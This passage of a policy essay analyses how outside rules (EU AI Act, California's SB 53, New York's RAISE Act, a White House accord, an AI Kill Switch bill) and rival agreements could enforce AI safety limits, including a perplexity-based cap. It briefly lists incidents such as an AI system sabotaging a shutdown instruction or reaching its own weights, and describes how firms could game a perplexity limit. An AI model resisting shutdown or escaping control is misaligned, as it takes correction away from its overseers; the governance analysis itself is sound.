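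Another approach is to allow an override but attach a penalty to it. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the economist Susanne Lohmann showed that a government can do better by appointing an independent central banker whom it can overrule only by accepting a penalty. The government accepts the banker's decisions in normal times and overrules them in a crisis. Fernhill could copy this by forfeiting part of its bond whenever it uses an exception. It would then use one only if it believed that stopping would do more harm than losing the money.

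Fernhill could also make stricter limits take effect immediately, but delay looser ones by six months and apply them only to models whose training hadn't yet started. It would take longer to correct a limit that was too strict, but Fernhill couldn't loosen a limit just to let a model that was about to fail pass.

Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have published version 3.0 in February 2026, but the old promise would have covered its existing models and any others already in training. Outsiders would have had six months to object. Anthropic thought the policy was distorting its work every day, so the delay would have been uncomfortable, but less of a burden than a pause. It would also have shown that Anthropic wasn't changing the rule to protect a particular model.

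## Gates enforced from outside: law, auditors and agreements between rivals

Outside rules can bind a developer more firmly than its own policy, because it can delete a six-month delay it wrote itself but can't repeal a law or cancel another company's promise. Some of these rules require a developer to publish a threshold, others let someone check whether the developer keeps to it, and a few let someone stop a release. By the end of 2026, governments mostly required only publication.

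### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included the leading American developers and companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to check whether its models had reached them. "In the extreme", the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below the threshold.

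This is nominally a hard gate, but each company chose its own thresholds, and the text provides for no inspector or penalty. The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several did so in the last few days before it, which suggests that a public promise with a deadline gets companies to publish. But by METR's count, only 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, and the others faced no formal consequences.

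### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

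Under the safety chapter, a developer writes down in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It divides each risk into measurable tiers, usually based on what a model can do, and allows a safety margin. It promises to continue development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take suitable measures, such as withholding the model or adding safeguards, and then reassess the risks. This rule stops a model by default, as a hard gate should, but the developer sets the tiers and decides whether a model is acceptable.

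Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, test a model directly or through experts, and tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these demands requests, but a provider that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

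Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop a release. A provider doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch, so the Commission would probably act only once the model was on sale. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the market, but these powers don't cover training runs, and a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

A provider can withdraw a voluntary safety commitment by publishing a new version. A less noticed provision could fix this. If a provider offers commitments while discussing a systemic risk with the Commission, the Commission can make them legally binding, though the provider still writes them.

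### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

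SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but sets no capability threshold of its own. If Fernhill's framework bars any model with a ratio above 1.5, releasing one would break California law. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Fernhill stood to gain $500 million from breaking its promise, against an expected cost of $240 million in lost customers and staff. With the same 0.8 chance of being caught, the maximum fine for one violation raises that expected cost to about $241 million.

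The European fine is much larger. If Fernhill had a turnover of $20 billion, it could lose up to $600 million, and the expected penalty would become

0.8 × (300 + 600) = $720 million

This is enough to make the promise hold. The power to withdraw the model also helps by reducing the $500 million gain itself.

Fernhill could also avoid the Californian fine by rewriting its framework. SB 53 requires a company to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days, but doesn't prevent the change. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, when the law was already in force. Anthropic and OpenAI also each keep a separate document for their legal duties, so the law binds them more clearly to that document than to their more ambitious voluntary policies.

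The law is more useful for exposing problems. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks, and may not punish certain employees who report a serious danger.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

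New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban when legislators passed it in June 2025, but amendments removed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to change it. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's. It requires developers to publish and follow a framework, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

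The original ban had no numerical limit, so a developer and a court could have disagreed about what "unreasonable" meant. But it would have applied to a company whose own framework was too lenient. Under the amended law, a company that sets a weak threshold has to do little more than publish it and follow it.

Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits, which California's legislators removed from SB 53 before passing it. An audit can reveal that Fernhill skipped a test or ignored its own limit. But it can stop a release only if somebody requires a clean audit before launch, as Fernhill required its laboratory's result before the servers would release a model.

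### The White House accord and the Kill Switch bill

The main federal agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

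The accord covers checking but contains no threshold or rule for halting a model. Companies that signed it promised to fix any serious fault they find, but they may keep the model running while they do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord also leaves each company to find its own auditor and sets no common test method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the text "morally binding", but that nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

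A House bill would go much further by requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

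The bill's thresholds are incidents rather than capabilities. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists several, including a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, and causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. After such an incident, the secretary of Homeland Security could order the developer to act, starting with smaller measures where these were enough. The developer would carry out the order itself, and officials could check its work through audits and inspections.

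This would fill part of the gap that capability thresholds left in 2026, when most halts followed break-ins. But Anadolu reports that the bill would apply only to a company that offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. So it might miss a model still in training, like the one that reached an outside chatbot in September.

Violations could bring fines of $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). At the higher rate, Fernhill would lose its $500 million gain in 25 days. A daily fine has the advantage of growing until the violation stops.

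Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a power immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would do the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His first point is strong, since some AI incidents last only minutes and the secretary would have to consult other officials before giving an order. But requiring developers to keep a working shutdown mechanism could help even if no official ever used the power, because developers could act sooner.

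| Rule | Who sets the threshold | Does crossing it legally stop anything? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Each company | No | None |
| EU AI Act and its code | Each company, under the code | Not automatically, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Each company | Only if the company's own framework says so | $1 million per violation |
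| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Each company | Only if the company's own framework says so | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Nobody | No | None |
| AI Kill Switch bill | Congress, as a list of incidents | Officials could order a halt | $20 million a day |

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

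For a random selection of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment can't show which change mattered most. Assessing an AI model is also much harder than measuring smoke, but that probably makes independence more important, because a lenient auditor has more room to interpret the evidence.

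An AI audit law could copy all three changes. Developers would pay into a fund, a regulator would assign qualified auditors, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests. The main obstacle is that few people can do this work.

### Why neither of two rivals halts alone

A company that would stop a release if its rivals did too may still refuse to stop first. Suppose Fernhill has one competitor, Larkspur, and both have models that failed a safety test. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting both profit and the danger of an accident. Fernhill's score comes first.

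| | Larkspur halts | Larkspur continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Fernhill halts** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **Fernhill continues** | 8, 0 | 5, 5 |

If Larkspur halts, Fernhill does better by halting too (10 rather than 8), because an accident would hurt it more than a short lead would help. If Larkspur continues, Fernhill does better by continuing (5 rather than 0), since halting would lose customers while the danger remained. Larkspur faces the same choice, so there are two stable outcomes, one in which both halt and one in which both continue. Both companies prefer the first, but if each expects the other to continue, both will continue and get 5 instead of 10. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare.

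Let r be the probability that Larkspur halts. Fernhill should halt if

10r > 8r + 5(1 − r)

So r must exceed 5/7, or about 71%. Fernhill may be right to continue even if it thinks Larkspur is more likely than not to halt.

OpenAI's complaint about pausing without knowing its rivals' standards describes a problem of this kind, as does Anthropic's argument about competitors.

### Promises that depend on each other

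Fernhill can reduce this risk by signing a promise to halt if Larkspur signs the same promise. If Larkspur refuses, Fernhill continues and still gets 5. If Larkspur signs, both halt and get 10. Signing is never worse than refusing, so both should sign.

If rival companies each promise to halt once the other has halted, both can wait forever without breaking the agreement. Each promise should instead depend on the other company's signature, and both halts should begin on a fixed date after the second signature.

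Adding more companies makes agreement harder. If each of six developers has an independent 90% chance of signing, the chance that all six sign is only 53%. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, made this criticism of an Anthropic pledge that applied only if every rival did the same, describing it as a pledge "that never has to be kept". If the agreement took effect once any five had signed, the chance of it taking effect would rise to 89%, but the five would need to be confident that the sixth couldn't do too much damage or gain too large a lead.

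A promise to halt is also worth little if the other side can secretly continue. Suppose an inspector would catch a cheating Larkspur early enough for Fernhill to restart and get 4 instead of 0. Fernhill should then keep its halt if

10r + 4(1 − r) > 8r + 5(1 − r)

Now r needs to exceed only one-third. Fernhill doesn't have to trust Larkspur much if it will quickly find out about any cheating.

The problem is worse if a company would actually prefer to continue while its rival halts. If that outcome were worth 12 rather than 8, each company would continue whatever the other did, and even a sincere-looking promise would be tempting to break. This is the well-known prisoner's dilemma. A company that cheats would get 12 if nobody notices, but 5 if its rival finds out early and restarts. With a probability d of detection, cheating doesn't pay if

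12(1 − d) + 5d < 10

So d must exceed 2/7, or about 29%. This is a modest requirement, but the inspector has to find the cheating before the company gains much from it.

Inspectors would need to verify when each training run started and how large it was, whether each model had passed the limit, and whether the safeguards were working. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an international authority with inspection powers, and noted that tracking computing power and energy use could help it. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. But an inspector outside the building would find it much harder to tell whether those chips were training a forbidden model or serving customers.

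Anthropic's six-week delay shows how little outsiders can currently check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the preparations are finished. Still, there is some reason to believe the delay was real, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, and a company can face legal action for false statements in a prospectus.

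An agreement between rivals to slow down could break competition law, which generally forbids companies from jointly restricting what they produce. A safety purpose might be a defence, but company lawyers would much prefer a statute that permitted or required the agreement.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of 22 November, OpenAI's Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a measure that such an agreement might use. He argued that developers should compare models by their perplexity, and he proposed common limits, based partly on this measure, that developers would not cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

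Perplexity comes from the probabilities a model gives to the next token in a text. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its average loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and its perplexity is e to the power of L. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one-half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Better models have lower values.

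Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for loss on a fixed sample of its internal code: about 0.99 for GPT‑3.5 and 0.91 for GPT‑4. Pachocki thinks unfamiliar capabilities may appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they would be and isn't proposing that range as the limit. He hasn't named a first limit or a date for it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

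He chose perplexity because he thinks most of a model's new and surprising abilities come from becoming better at prediction. He expects AI to help improve training methods as soon as 2027, which could make progress too fast for people to monitor. A limit on perplexity would apply no matter how much of the research AI had done. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

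Perplexity also has a practical advantage as a gate over tests with human novices. Software can calculate it throughout training and could stop a run at the limit before anyone had used the finished model.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on Pachocki's idea in their OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, because even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond people's control if nobody understood it. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria at the first threshold would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. One milestone Pachocki suggests is an alternative to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

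This is structured like an if-then commitment shared by several companies, but it does not specify the limit, the test for monitorability or the penalty. The post acknowledges that interpreting the standards will take some judgement. InfoCom notes that it also does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

### Problems with perplexity as a shared measure

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists the weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki himself acknowledges: it misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, is hard to compare between companies that use different data, and doesn't correspond to any task people care about.

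Regulators would also have to choose a limit on a model's loss without knowing the lowest possible loss. That minimum is above zero because text is never perfectly predictable, and small improvements near it may bring large jumps in ability. A fall in loss from 0.70 to 0.68 closes a fifth of the remaining gap if the minimum is 0.60, but only a fifteenth if it is 0.40.

O'Shei (2026) adds in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 300. One divides it into 250 tokens, for a loss of 1.2 per token and a perplexity of 3.3. The other uses 200 tokens, for a loss of 1.5 per token and a perplexity of 4.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives both models the same score, 0.3, but doesn't correct for differences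 in training data.

O'Shei's more serious objection is that a model's skill at predicting text can't show what it will do when given access to other systems. He would test how well models complete tasks and whether they respect limits on their access. His objection is a good reason to combine perplexity with other tests, as Pachocki also proposes, but a weaker reason to drop perplexity, because a crude measure can still indicate that a model needs closer study.

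A hard limit would also give companies near it a reason to want a higher score, although developers normally want a low one. A company could easily raise its score by leaving some text that resembles the test sample out of the training data, or by stopping pretraining early and putting the computing power into RL. Either method could produce a very capable model that stays within the limit. An outside tester would need secret test texts covering many subjects, and a second limit on the finished model's abilities.

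### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei published his proposals for legislation on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes five parts, all of which would apply only to frontier companies:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
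- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, on the model of bank supervision.
- A much more capable new model could not help develop the next one for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and block models that passed them without matching improvements in safety.

The second and fifth parts of Amodei's proposal would create a legal hard gate, which none of the American laws provides. An agency would set the limit, as regulators do in aviation and nuclear power, and a company that failed could not approve its own release. He proposes no values for the thresholds, so nobody can yet judge how strict the gate would be.

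The waiting period is more concrete. If a company must wait 90 days before using each new model to help build its successor, it can complete at most about four such steps a year, however fast its training becomes. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days would allow up to 26. The exception for safety work could become a large loophole, because the same research can improve both safety and capability. The embedded evaluators could check how companies used the exception.

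### Rules written by the companies they bind

The companies proposing these rules would also have to follow them, and could benefit if the rules kept others out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that rules for developers with large legal teams let those developers shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

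Exempting smaller companies helps them at first, but they would face the full cost just as they became serious competitors. A fixed limit on capability could instead help them catch up, since the leaders would have to stop at it. Whether such rules protect the largest companies therefore depends on details such as who pays for the tests and how long approval takes.

A regulator could use the industry's knowledge without giving it control. Companies could propose measures and share data, while an agency with no stake in the result chose the limit, kept the test questions secret and decided who had passed. Officials who can block a model need checks on their power too, such as published reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal. The model would stay blocked during an appeal.

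Other critics think Amodei's law would be too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States doesn't have nearly that long a lead over China, so he thinks a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement.

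Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume cautiously if China refuses. The payoff table shows why moving first might make sense. Suppose Fernhill halts alone for the first tenth of the period, and its score builds up evenly. If Larkspur doesn't follow, Fernhill restarts and gets about 4.5 instead of 5. If Larkspur follows quickly, both get nearly 10. A short halt is worthwhile if the chance that it leads Larkspur to join is more than about 9%.

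That calculation assumes that Fernhill can catch up after restarting and that Larkspur would otherwise have continued. If a brief pause could cause a country to lose its lead permanently, the required chance would be much higher. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.
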